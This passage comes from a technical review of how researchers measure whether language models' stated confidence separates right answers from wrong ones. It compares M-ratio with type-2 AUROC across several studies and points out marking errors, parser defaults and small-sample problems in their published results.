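Version 1 concluded that Mistral was the least efficient model, but in version 2 Mistral came first. Version 1 also advised developers to prefer models with a high M-ratio, and reported that Gemma beat Mistral when each answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about. Gemma's higher accuracy alone could explain that result.

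Results for particular subjects changed just as much. In version 1, Mistral's M-ratio was lowest in arts and literature, at 0.68, but in version 2 its confidence carried the most information in that subject. Gemma's M-ratio of 1.51 in geography was the highest of all 16 in version 1, but its information value in geography was the lowest of all 16 in version 2. According to the note on version 2, the finding about subjects is unchanged, which is true only in that the subjects still differ.

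### The same measure in two number formats

A companion study shows how unstable the relabelled ratio can be. Developers often *quantise* a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, put the same 3,000 TriviaQA questions to Llama 3 8B Instruct at about 5 bits per weight and at 16. In the table, "implied distance" is the distance between two equal-width bell curves that would produce the observed type-2 AUROC.

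| Subject and format | Type-2 AUROC | d' | Implied distance | Meta-d' | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts, 5-bit | 0.710 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Arts, 16-bit | 0.680 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 1.54 |
| History, 5-bit | 0.669 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| History, 16-bit | 0.672 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Geography, 5-bit | 0.629 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 1.21 |
| Geography, 16-bit | 0.668 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
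| Science, 5-bit | 0.619 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 1.35 |
| Science, 16-bit | 0.643 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 1.44 |

Changing the number format moves arts from the worst M-ratio of the four subjects to the best, but doesn't change the order of the subjects by type-2 AUROC. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two sets of M-ratios. The published ranks give −0.20, though the difference is immaterial with four subjects.

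Cacioli concludes that quantisation rearranges metacognitive efficiency across subjects, because it shifts d' by different amounts in each. Noise is a simpler explanation. In all eight rows, the implied distance lies between d' and meta-d', as expected if both were rough estimates of that distance. When one estimate is too low and the other too high, dividing one by the other exaggerates the error. The estimates of meta-d' are rough, since a 95% interval for a change in science ran from −0.46 to 0.42, wider than the whole range of meta-d' in the table.

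Version 1 of the larger study gives another reason for doubt. It tested the same model in the same 5-bit format on other TriviaQA questions, and science had the lowest M-ratio of the four subjects (0.79), while arts had 1.13. In the new 5-bit results, science has the highest M-ratio and arts the lowest, so the order can change even when the format doesn't.

The stability of type-2 AUROC is also partly luck. In the 16-bit format, the scores for history and geography differ by only 0.004, so a slightly different set of questions could have reversed their order. Type-2 AUROC is still the safer measure here, because its calculation doesn't magnify small errors.

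### Did better models have worse self-knowledge?

Version 2 of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* reported that the more accurate a model was on TriviaQA, the less informative its confidence was. The rank correlation between accuracy and normalised metacognitive information was −1.00.

Cacioli was cautious about this result and offered an explanation that doesn't involve self-knowledge. A weak model makes many crude mistakes, which tend to come with low confidence and are easy to tell from right answers. A stronger model no longer makes those mistakes, and its remaining errors are near misses, for which high confidence is reasonable. Normalised metacognitive information adjusts for how many answers are wrong but not for how hard the errors are to detect. Dayan's meta-I₁ᵣ would come closer to correcting for this difficulty, but it needs a d' from a two-way choice.

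The normalisation made little difference on TriviaQA, where the four models had similar accuracies, but it mattered a good deal on Natural Questions. Accuracy there ran from about 10% for Mistral to 28% for Gemma, so the entropy of correctness ranged from 0.48 to 0.86 bits. Mistral had the highest normalised value, 0.243, against 0.192 for Llama Instruct. Multiplying by the entropies to undo the normalisation gives 0.117 bits for Mistral and 0.146 for Llama Instruct, so Mistral led only because its entropy was lower.

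Version 2 also says the models rank in the same order on both datasets, but in the published values Llama base was ahead of Llama Instruct on TriviaQA (0.292 to 0.276) and behind it on Natural Questions (0.140 to 0.192). So the inverse relation on Natural Questions was −0.80, not perfect, even before the marking was corrected.

### Right answers marked wrong

Version 3, dated 30 July 2026, reported that the automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers. With corrected marks, the correlation between accuracy and metacognitive information weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on one dataset and to 0.00 on the other. With only four models, even −0.80 is weak evidence, because 4 of the 24 possible orders would give a correlation at least that negative. Testing for a correlation needs a much larger sample, such as a dataset of 33 models.

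Open questions are especially prone to this kind of error because a right answer can be phrased in many ways. Cacioli's original scorer accepted an answer if it matched one on a list or was at least 85% similar to one by a standard text comparison. A correct answer inside a longer sentence can fail this test. For example, "The capital is Canberra" is only 52% similar to "Canberra".

Missed answers do more than lower a model's accuracy. They join the pile of supposed mistakes and take their confidence ratings with them. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the scorer misses 15 of those 60:

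| Marking | Right: high / low confidence | Wrong: high / low confidence | Share correct | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 45 / 15 | 10 / 30 | 60% | 0.75 |
| Misses 15 low-confidence right answers | 45 / 0 | 10 / 45 | 45% | 0.91 |
| Misses 15 high-confidence right answers | 30 / 15 | 25 / 30 | 45% | 0.61 |

The model and its confidence are the same in every row. A scorer that tends to mark correct low-confidence answers as wrong makes a model look both less knowledgeable and more self-aware. If it does this more for some models than for others, it can create an inverse relation between accuracy and metacognitive sensitivity where none exists.

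The results for Llama Instruct may show this pattern. In version 2, it had 54% accuracy and a type-2 AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA. In the quantisation study, it had 68% accuracy in the 16-bit format, and its AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.71 across subjects and formats. A scorer that marked low-confidence right answers as wrong would produce both the lower accuracy and the higher AUROC in version 2, although the questions also differed.

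Three findings held under the new marking. Confidence is more informative in some subjects than in others. Changing the temperature alters accuracy but leaves metacognitive information fairly stable. The spread of confidence differs between right and wrong answers, so the standard formula for meta-d', which assumes bell curves of equal width, would fit these data poorly even if the questions had offered a two-way choice.

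Marking errors also distort measured calibration, because a confident right answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found such errors in its own scores. Exact matching had treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers, and the answer key wrongly credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles when the model had correctly said eight. Fixing such cases raised accuracy by four points for a DeepSeek model and three points for Claude Sonnet, and made both look noticeably better calibrated.

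The same study also applied type-2 AUROC to longer text by checking individual claims in generated biographies. Of 100 claims, 83 were supported, 5 were false, and 12 lacked enough evidence to decide. Average confidence was 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the false ones, and type-2 AUROC was 0.88. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* treats the score as descriptive because it depends on only five false claims. The score also excludes the undecided claims, which may include some of the errors that are hardest to detect.

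### Which numbers models choose on a confidence scale

Relabelling also affects research on verbalised confidence. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), a later version of *Rescaling confidence*, tested whether the range of numbers offered to a model changes the quality of its confidence ratings. It used four-option questions from MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge), multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA (which covers common misconceptions) and open-answer school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Six models answered under every scale, and one comparison also included Llama 3 8B Instruct.

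When asked for a number from 0 to 100, no model used more than 28 different values, and the three most common made up 78% to 92% of each model's ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, which it gave 42% of the time.

The researchers then varied the scale. This table shows their average M-ratios:

| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
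| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.71 | not tested |

M-ratio was highest on the 0–20 scale for every model, and it fell sharply when the scale started at 60. Dai and Wang also checked one or two models at higher temperatures and with reworded prompts, and M-ratio was still higher on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale. They therefore recommend a 0–20 scale.

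### What the scale experiments can support

The trouble is in the formulas. Dai and Wang compute d' from the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers whose confidence exceeds a cut:

d' = z(share of right answers above the cut) − z(share of wrong answers above the cut)

They use the same formula for meta-d', with the cut at 0.9 or 0.95 on confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For d', they place the cut at the model's "own Type-1 decision criterion", but they don't explain what that would be for a four-option question or a mathematics problem. If the two cuts were the same, M-ratio would necessarily be 1. They say they set the confidence criteria as Maniscalco and Lau did, but d' still has no source separate from the confidence ratings. An M-ratio of 0.92 therefore can't mean that GPT-5.2 used 92% of its information when rating its confidence.

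The fixed cuts also cause a problem when the scale changes. A reply of 95 becomes 0.95 on the 0–100 scale, which is above the cut at 0.9, but only 0.875 on the 60–100 scale, which is below it. A model that replied 95 whatever the range could therefore get a different meta-d' even though its behaviour hadn't changed. On the 0–5 scale, only a reply of 5 is above either cut, so if a model is right more often when it replies 4 than when it replies 3, that difference doesn't count towards its meta-d'.

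Type-2 AUROC would have avoided both problems, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0–100 scale, so their AUROCs can't show whether the 0–20 scale is better. Some of the AUROCs they report are also impossible given their other figures. For every 1,000 answers, Gemini got 780 right (78%) and 220 wrong. It gave 684 of the 1,000 a confidence of 100, and of those, 540 were right (79%) and 144 were wrong.

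The 144 wrong answers have the highest rating, 100, so no right answer can outrank them. The 540 right answers rated 100 tie with them, and each tie counts as half a pair, which gives 144 × 540 / 2 = 38,880. At best, all 780 right answers outrank the other 76 wrong ones, which adds 780 × 76 = 59,280. There are 780 × 220 = 171,600 pairs of right and wrong answers, so the highest possible type-2 AUROC is 98,160 / 171,600 = 0.57, but the reported value is 0.79.

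Averaging over datasets doesn't explain the gap, since the same calculation gives limits of 0.58, 0.63 and 0.64 for the three datasets. Qwen3 30B, the other model whose most common reply was 100, has a reported AUROC of 0.74, above its limits of 0.66 to 0.71. Either the AUROCs or the accuracy figures for the most common reply must be wrong. The summary figures also differ from the averages of the detailed ones. GPT-5.2's accuracy, for example, is 81% in the summary but averages 79% across the three datasets.

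The distributions of replies are better evidence, because interpreting them requires neither marking the answers nor signal detection theory. Models reply disproportionately often with a few round numbers and adapt poorly to unusual ranges. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of replies fell clearly outside the permitted range, depending on the model. When the scale started at 60, the replies bunched together instead of spreading over the new range. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings spanned about 12 points on the 0–100 scale and about 3 points on the 60–100 scale. Such bunching produces more ties, so it probably does lower metacognitive sensitivity, but how much is unknown.

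The evidence that a 0–20 scale improves calibration is weak, because most of the apparent gain came from how the bins divided up the answers. With bins of equal width, GPT-5.2's expected calibration error on MMLU was 0.082 on the 0–100 scale and 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. With equal numbers of answers in each bin, the errors were 0.051 and 0.048. The same change of bins reduced Llama 4 Maverick's improvement from 0.033 to 0.003.

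### Turning questions into two-way choices

A researcher who wants an M-ratio can change the questions instead of relabelling the answers. Wang, Wu and colleagues did this with the DMC framework in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (AAAI 2025). They paired the right option in each multiple-choice question with each wrong one, so a four-option question became three two-option questions. They asked each of these twice, once with the right option as A and once as B, which made six questions in all.

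This gives the model two kinds of stimulus, questions whose answer is A and questions whose answer is B, and a real choice between two responses. The A and B answers alone give d', which the framework treats as the model's actual ability. The numbers of right and wrong answers at each confidence level give a required ability, which is in effect meta-d'. The score is the required ability divided by the actual ability.

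The result is effectively M-ratio under another name. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* describes the method as closely related to meta-d' and criticises the new terminology for hiding the connection. One difference is that the standard fitting method weights each count by how often it occurs, while Wang and colleagues convert the counts to proportions and minimise the squared differences. Their method therefore gives a pattern seen in 10 wrong answers as much influence as one seen in 500 right answers, which makes the estimate less precise for accurate models.

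DMC avoids the circularity of relabelling. A model that chose well between A and B but rated its confidence at random would have a high actual ability and a required ability near zero, so its score would be near zero. However, DMC changes the task. Recognising the right answer beside one alternative is easier than producing it unaided, and a model that can only pick A or B cannot invent an answer. The six versions of each question are also far from independent, and pairs with an absurd wrong option are mixed with pairs with a tempting one. Mixing easy and hard pairs in this way can inflate M-ratio.

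The experiments covered eight datasets, from mathematics to business ethics, and six ways of obtaining confidence. Three of those were tested on all three models:

| Source of confidence | LLaMA 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated when asked directly | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Stated for several candidate answers | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

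GPT-4 scored highest with every source of confidence ratings. The source mattered even more than the model, since LLaMA 2 with repeated answers scored slightly higher than GPT-4 with directly stated confidence. Part of that difference may come from how fine-grained each source's ratings are, because Wang and colleagues sorted all the ratings into levels without equalising how often each level occurred.

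The researchers argued that DMC separates metacognition from ability at the task, pointing out that its scores barely changed between datasets, while AUROC and calibration error varied widely. This is weak evidence, because a measure that always gave the same score would vary even less. The comparison with AUROC is also odd, because for GPT-3.5's directly stated confidence, the standard deviation of AUROC across datasets was 73% of its average. For eight scores between 0.5 and 1, that figure can't exceed about 40%, so either some of the scores were well below chance or the calculation was unusual.

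The DMC scores vary less than sampling error should allow. For the same model and source, all eight lie between 0.319 and 0.328, with a standard deviation of about 0.003. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, the 95% interval for GPT-5's M-ratio ran from 0.81 to 0.92 even with 10,000 sentences, a standard error of about 0.03. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so a standard error of 0.003 would take roughly a million answers per dataset. Even if GPT-3.5 could tell its right answers from its wrong ones equally well in mathematics, medicine and ethics, its measured scores should have differed by much more than this. The design of DMC is sound, but the small spread in its published scores needs to be explained before anyone relies on them.

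## Surveys of many models on one benchmark

Four models are too few to show whether more accurate models are worse at judging their own answers. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) compares 33 models from eight families, which answered MMLU questions in March and April 2026. The sample contained 1,500 four-option questions, 250 from each of six subject groups. The models answered each question in a separate conversation, giving a letter and then a confidence from 0 (pure guess) to 100 (certain), without being asked to reason first. Twelve runs stopped early, and 46,157 answers remained after exclusions.

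Type-2 AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows eight of the models, with totals summed from the published error counts.

| Model | Share correct | Wrong answers | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.1% | 74 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.1% | 73 | 0.731 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.3% | 86 | 0.708 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.9% | 91 | 0.771 |
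| GPT-5.4 | 89.5% | 157 | 0.649 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 88.1% | 179 | 0.793 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.6% | 321 | 0.565 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 917 | 0.498 |

Across all 33 models, those with higher accuracy tend to have higher type-2 AUROC, with a rank correlation of about 0.77 in the published figures. Cacioli first reported the opposite pattern for four models. The correlation across 33 models doesn't show that stronger models have better self-knowledge, because skill and lucky guesses also affect type-2 AUROC.

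Comparing models of similar accuracy is fairer. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash got the same share of questions right, but Opus scored 0.075 higher. GPT-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, scored 0.144 higher than GPT-5.4, which was slightly more accurate. Those last two scores each have a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

Tied confidence ratings may explain part of such gaps. Cacioli (2026) reports in *Screen Before You Interpret* that the median model gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the questions. Gemma 3 1B gave exactly 100 on 96% of them. Even if all its lower ratings had been on wrong answers, its type-2 AUROC could not have exceeded 0.53, barely above the chance level of 0.5.

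### Differences between subjects

| Subject group | Mean type-2 AUROC | Models scoring highest here | Models scoring lowest here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best in applied and professional subjects such as law, medicine and accounting. To test whether this depended on a few questions, Cacioli redrew the questions at random 500 times. The applied group came first every time, and formal reasoning and natural science each finished in the bottom two in more than 90% of the redraws. The order of the middle groups is uncertain, and the applied group's lead over factual recall was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

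Difficulty alone doesn't explain the order. Models were least accurate on applied questions (82.8%) and most accurate on the humanities (92.2%), which came fourth in the order. Cacioli suggests that applied questions often depend on a specific fact, so whether a model has learned it may leave a clearer internal trace, while a model can get a formal problem wrong after a series of plausible steps. Nobody has tested this by looking inside the models.

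Another possible explanation is that some groups combine easy and hard subjects, which can raise type-2 AUROC.

The ranking is solid for these six collections of questions, but it may not hold for law or mathematics in general. Among the 47 individual subjects with at least 30 errors across all models, applied subjects did not score significantly higher than formal and scientific ones, and subjects in the same group were no more alike than subjects in different groups.

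### Too few errors to measure

The 33 models and six subject groups make 198 combinations. The median combination has 20 errors, but 28 combinations have fewer than 10, and one has two. Opus 4.6 made eight errors on 250 humanities questions, so each error has a weight of one eighth in its score of 0.704. The 95% interval for that score runs from 0.42 to 0.94.

A narrow interval can also be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.485 on natural science, with an interval from 0.470 to 0.497, and 0.889 on applied questions. Cacioli concludes that the difference is not sampling noise and that the model's confidence on science is at chance. But the science score is based on only seven errors in 171 answers. The score and interval are what one would expect if all seven errors and 159 of the 164 right answers had the top confidence rating.

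Cacioli calculated the intervals by *bootstrapping*, or repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed answers. If every observed error has the top rating, so will every error in the new samples, and the interval won't reflect the chance of a less confident error. Even if the model had low confidence in 35% of its science errors overall, seven errors would all have the top rating about one time in 20, and the true score could be as high as 0.67. The advantage on applied questions is probably real, but seven errors are too few to show that confidence on science is at chance.

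Wrong answer keys could distort these scores, as wrong labels could in the sentiment task. If 1% of the keys were wrong and Opus 4.6 answered those questions correctly with its usual confidence, its type-2 AUROC would be about 0.88 instead of 0.81, counting only its real errors as errors.

To test reliability, Cacioli split the questions in half at random and compared the scores. The overall score had a correlation of 0.868 between halves across the 33 models, and a second sample of 500 MMLU questions gave 0.88 for 20 of them. The correlation depends partly on how much the test-takers differ, as it does in human data, and the four Gemma 3 models near chance widen the range of scores.

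High reliability across all the models therefore doesn't establish the order of the top six, which score between 0.792 and 0.806. When Cacioli retested GLM-5 three months later, its answers were right or wrong as before on 98.5% of the questions, but its type-2 AUROC on those 598 questions rose from 0.697 to 0.759.

The pattern of a single model's scores across the six groups was far less reliable, with a median correlation between halves of about 0.16. So a model's high score in natural science is little reason to trust its confidence on science questions more than another model's.

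### Monitoring gain and error removal

A new model can score higher than its predecessor by becoming less confident in the errors it still makes, which is a monitoring gain. It can also score higher by no longer making the errors that its predecessor was confident about, which is error removal. This invented example starts with a model that gets 900 of 1,000 questions right:

| Model | Right: high / low confidence | Wrong: high / low confidence | Type-2 AUROC |
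|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 800 / 100 | 60 / 40 | 0.64 |
| New model doubts 30 of the confident errors | 800 / 100 | 30 / 70 | 0.79 |
| New model corrects 43 of the confident errors | 843 / 100 | 17 / 40 | 0.80 |

The model in the last row gives each question the same confidence as the old model did. Its score rises only because it gets more of the high-confidence questions right. This benefits users, who face 17 confident errors instead of 60, but it isn't evidence of better self-knowledge.

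To tell the two apart, Cacioli checked how a newer model did on the questions that an older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70.

| Older and newer model | Questions | Newer model right | Change in confidence where still wrong | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 | 80 | 35% | −7.9 points | 0.708 to 0.798 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.7 | 80 | 45% | −6.6 points | 0.708 to 0.792 |
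| DeepSeek V3.2 and R1 | 135 | 47% | −1.8 points | 0.734 to 0.769 |
| Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B | 321 | 83% | −2.7 points | 0.565 to 0.771 |

Cacioli classifies the two Opus steps as monitoring gains and the step from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 as mainly error removal. The error totals fit this reading. Opus 4.1 made 86 errors and Opus 4.5 made 79, so most of the improvement had to come from changes in confidence. Gemma's errors fell from 321 to 91, and on the questions that Gemma 3 got right and Gemma 4 got wrong, Gemma 4's average confidence was still 90.8.

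The details make the contrast less sharp. Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 89.1 to 81.2 on the questions it still got wrong, and by almost the same amount, from 85.7 to 77.9, on those it now got right. Within this set of 80 questions, it was still more confident on average when it was wrong. The gain seems to come from lower confidence across the whole set, compared with the other 1,420 questions. So Opus 4.5 may have become better at recognising hard questions, but not at picking out its own errors among them.

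Gemma 4's confidence rose by 2.4 points on the questions it corrected and fell by 2.7 points on those it still got wrong, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. These small changes could matter a lot if they altered the order of the ratings. Correcting errors can't be the whole explanation either. Nearly all of Gemma 3's errors had a confidence of at least 70, so few low-confidence errors could have remained after the corrections.

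### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) measured confidence by asking models for decisions instead of numbers. After answering each question, a model chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer, and whether to bet that it was correct. Twenty models answered 524 questions in six sets, which covered learning, judging factual claims, social understanding, attention, comparing magnitudes and deciding whether to ask for a hint. One question was whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger.

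The main score is the *withdraw delta*:

withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

In the corrected data, GPT-5.4 withdrew 11 of its 28 wrong answers (39.3%) and 12.5% of its right ones, so its withdraw delta is 0.268. If keeping an answer counts as high confidence, the delta equals H2 − F2, and the type-2 AUROC is (1 + 0.268)/2 = 0.63.

The original paper, from April 2026, says that the ranking by accuracy was roughly the reverse of the ranking by withdraw delta. But it also reports a correlation of 0.16 between the two measures, so they were almost unrelated. It cites Cacioli's similar result from four models as support, but that result mostly disappeared once errors in marking the answers were fixed.

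The battery also had marking errors. In one set, which asked for free-text answers, at least 83 of the 168 answers marked wrong were right. DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer 71 of the 72 questions in this set, but the software recorded nearly all of these refusals as answers the model had kept and bet on, then marked them wrong. This led to a false finding that R1 was more confident when it was wrong.

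In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli drops the free-text set and reanalyses the other 452 questions. R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers, so its decisions are useless for filtering. It made only six errors, too few to show whether its withdrawals were related to correctness.

Scarce errors also make it hard to prove that a model keeps almost everything, right or wrong. Cacioli's standard for blanket confidence is that a model keeps at least 95% of its errors and that the 95% interval for this share lies entirely above 90%. If a model keeps all of its n errors, the lower end of the interval is

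n / (n + 3.84)

This exceeds 0.9 only when n, the number of errors, is at least 35. A model with 95% accuracy would need to answer about 700 questions to make that many errors, and half of the 20 models made fewer. A model that kept exactly 95% of its errors would need 139 errors to exceed 0.9. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, but the interval for its share starts at 80%, so the result does not establish blanket confidence.

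Across the 20 models in both studies, battery scores did not predict Atlas scores (rank correlation 0.00). R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking did badly on the battery or made too few errors to judge, yet they scored between 0.745 and 0.769 in the Atlas. On the battery, three Gemma 3 models withdrew wrong answers significantly more often than right ones, but their stated confidence scored between 0.498 and 0.565 in the Atlas.

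With only 20 models, the 95% interval for this correlation runs from about −0.44 to 0.44, so a moderate relation is still possible. The two studies also used different questions and different ways of expressing confidence, and the comparison can't show which difference matters. Atlas scores carry over to new MMLU questions, but nobody has repeated the battery. Until someone does, a good result on either test is weak evidence about how a model would do on the other.

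### When a missing rating became a 50

Cacioli has withdrawn two claims made in the first version of the Atlas. The first was that GPT-oss-120B showed a distinct kind of failure, because it had the most variable confidence of any model but a type-2 AUROC of only 0.530. The second was that training matters more than size, because the smaller GPT-oss-20B scored much higher. Cacioli withdrew them because 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 confidence values did not come from the model. The parser, the program that extracts the ratings, had filled in 50 whenever it found no confidence in a response.

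GPT-oss-120B never gave a rating of 50 itself, so Cacioli could identify and remove every default. The remaining 518 answers have a type-2 AUROC of 0.800. The published counts show how the defaults hid this. If we assume that all the real ratings were above 50, there are four kinds of pair:

| Right answer's rating | Wrong answer's rating | Share of all pairs | Score for these pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
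| Real | Real | 12% | 0.80 |
| Real | Default | 22% | 1 |
| Default | Real | 23% | 0 |
| Default | Default | 42% | 0.5 |

The weighted average is 0.53, which matches the score in the first version. The parser's defaults affected 88% of the pairs, and the right answer ranked above the wrong one in about half of those.

The corrected score is also uncertain. It is based on 54 errors, and the model omitted its confidence more often in some subjects than in others, so the remaining answers are not a random sample. Excluding the model does not change the order of the subject groups.

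### Models released since the Atlas

The newest models in the Atlas, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, date from spring 2026. In November, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) published scores for several later models in *EarthRecord*. Their task was quite different from MMLU. Models working as agents analysed decades of raw satellite data, answered questions about changes on the ground, and gave a confidence from 0 to 1. The scores cover three attempts at each of 226 questions, excluding attempts in which the model abstained because of insufficient evidence. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and abstention figures.

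| Model | Type-2 AUROC | Wrong answers (approx.) | Attempts declined (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.85 | 45 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 76 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 67 | 1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.79 | 42 | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 41 | 13% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.76 | 67 | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.70 | 133 | 18% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.67 | 126 | 41% |

The leading models again made few errors, and those errors are not independent because each question appears three times. Declining to answer also changes which answers are scored. GPT-6.1 Terra has the highest score, but it declined 43% of its attempts at questions about what was on the ground, such as whether a forest had burned. Sonnet 5.5 scored almost as high while answering nearly everything, which is stronger evidence that its confidence is useful.

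Not all of these models gave mostly high confidence ratings. Opus 5.5 gave a confidence of 0.9 or more for only 1.9% of its answers, and all of those were right. Gemini 3 Flash did so for 89% of its answers, 85% of which were right, and its type-2 AUROC was 0.67.

Other recent scores come from different tasks. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports 0.826 for the stated confidence of Gemini 3.5 Flash on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports 0.895 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions, but this score uses the probability assigned to the chosen option, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.67 for GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence.

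Nobody appears to have published a type-2 AUROC for the stated confidence of Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The closest result for Fable 5 is in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), where models tried to identify a teenager's writing. Fable 5's confidence correlated at 0.12 with correctness over 324 answers. If the ratings roughly followed bell curves, the type-2 AUROC would be about 0.57.

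## People and language models answering the same questions

A type-2 AUROC of 0.7 is hard to judge without knowing how people would score. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave the same questions to chatbots and to American volunteers recruited online, in five studies between November 2023 and March 2025. The researchers typed every chatbot conversation by hand, as an ordinary user would, and used the best free version of each chatbot at the time.

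In the first study, 502 people, about 50 each week, predicted the winners of that week's professional football games. ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard did the same once a week. In the second, 106 people predicted the winners of nine Oscar categories the day before the ceremony, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra did so 15 times each. In the third, a drawing game, 164 people had 15 seconds to guess what each of 20 quick sketches showed. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash played it 30 times each.

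The last two studies each tested 110 people and four chatbots, running each chatbot 100 times. One asked 22 trivia questions about whether a number was above or below a given value, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. The other asked 30 similar questions about an unnamed university's sports teams, course ratings and bookstore prices, using data that wasn't available online.

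The people and the models rated their confidence in each answer and also estimated how many answers they had got right. Cash and colleagues measured calibration as the average absolute difference between the estimated and actual totals, rather than by comparing confidence with accuracy at each confidence level. They had also planned to report gamma, but dropped it after reviewers' comments. The table converts all totals to percentages.

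| Task | Who | Correct | Estimated afterwards | Average error of estimate | Type-2 AUROC, all answers pooled | Type-2 AUROC, average per participant or run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | People | 61% | 59% | 16 points | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Football | ChatGPT | 66% | 67% | 9 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Football | Bard | 57% | 66% | 11 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Oscars | People | 41% | 48% | 18 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
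| Oscars | ChatGPT | 58% | 65% | 14 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Oscars | Gemini | 68% | 68% | 9 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Drawings | People | 62% | 64% | 12 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Drawings | ChatGPT | 63% | 80% | 18 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Drawings | Gemini | 5% | 72% | 67 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Trivia | People | 52% | 44% | 17 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Trivia | ChatGPT | 63% | 78% | 16 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Trivia | Gemini | 45% | 75% | 30 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
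| Trivia | Claude Sonnet | 73% | 68% | 7 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Trivia | Claude Haiku | 60% | 62% | 9 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| University | People | 52% | 56% | 14 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| University | ChatGPT | 54% | 76% | 22 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| University | Gemini | 56% | 67% | 12 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| University | Claude Sonnet | 64% | 68% | 5 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| University | Claude Haiku | 47% | 58% | 12 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

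Cash and colleagues conclude that models and people separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with perhaps a slight advantage for the models. They scored 14 comparisons in two ways and counted the results as 28, of which the models did better in 10, tied in 14 and did worse in 4. With all answers pooled, the models did better in 6 comparisons and worse in none. With a separate score for each participant, they did better in 4 and worse in 4, so the apparent advantage comes entirely from pooling.

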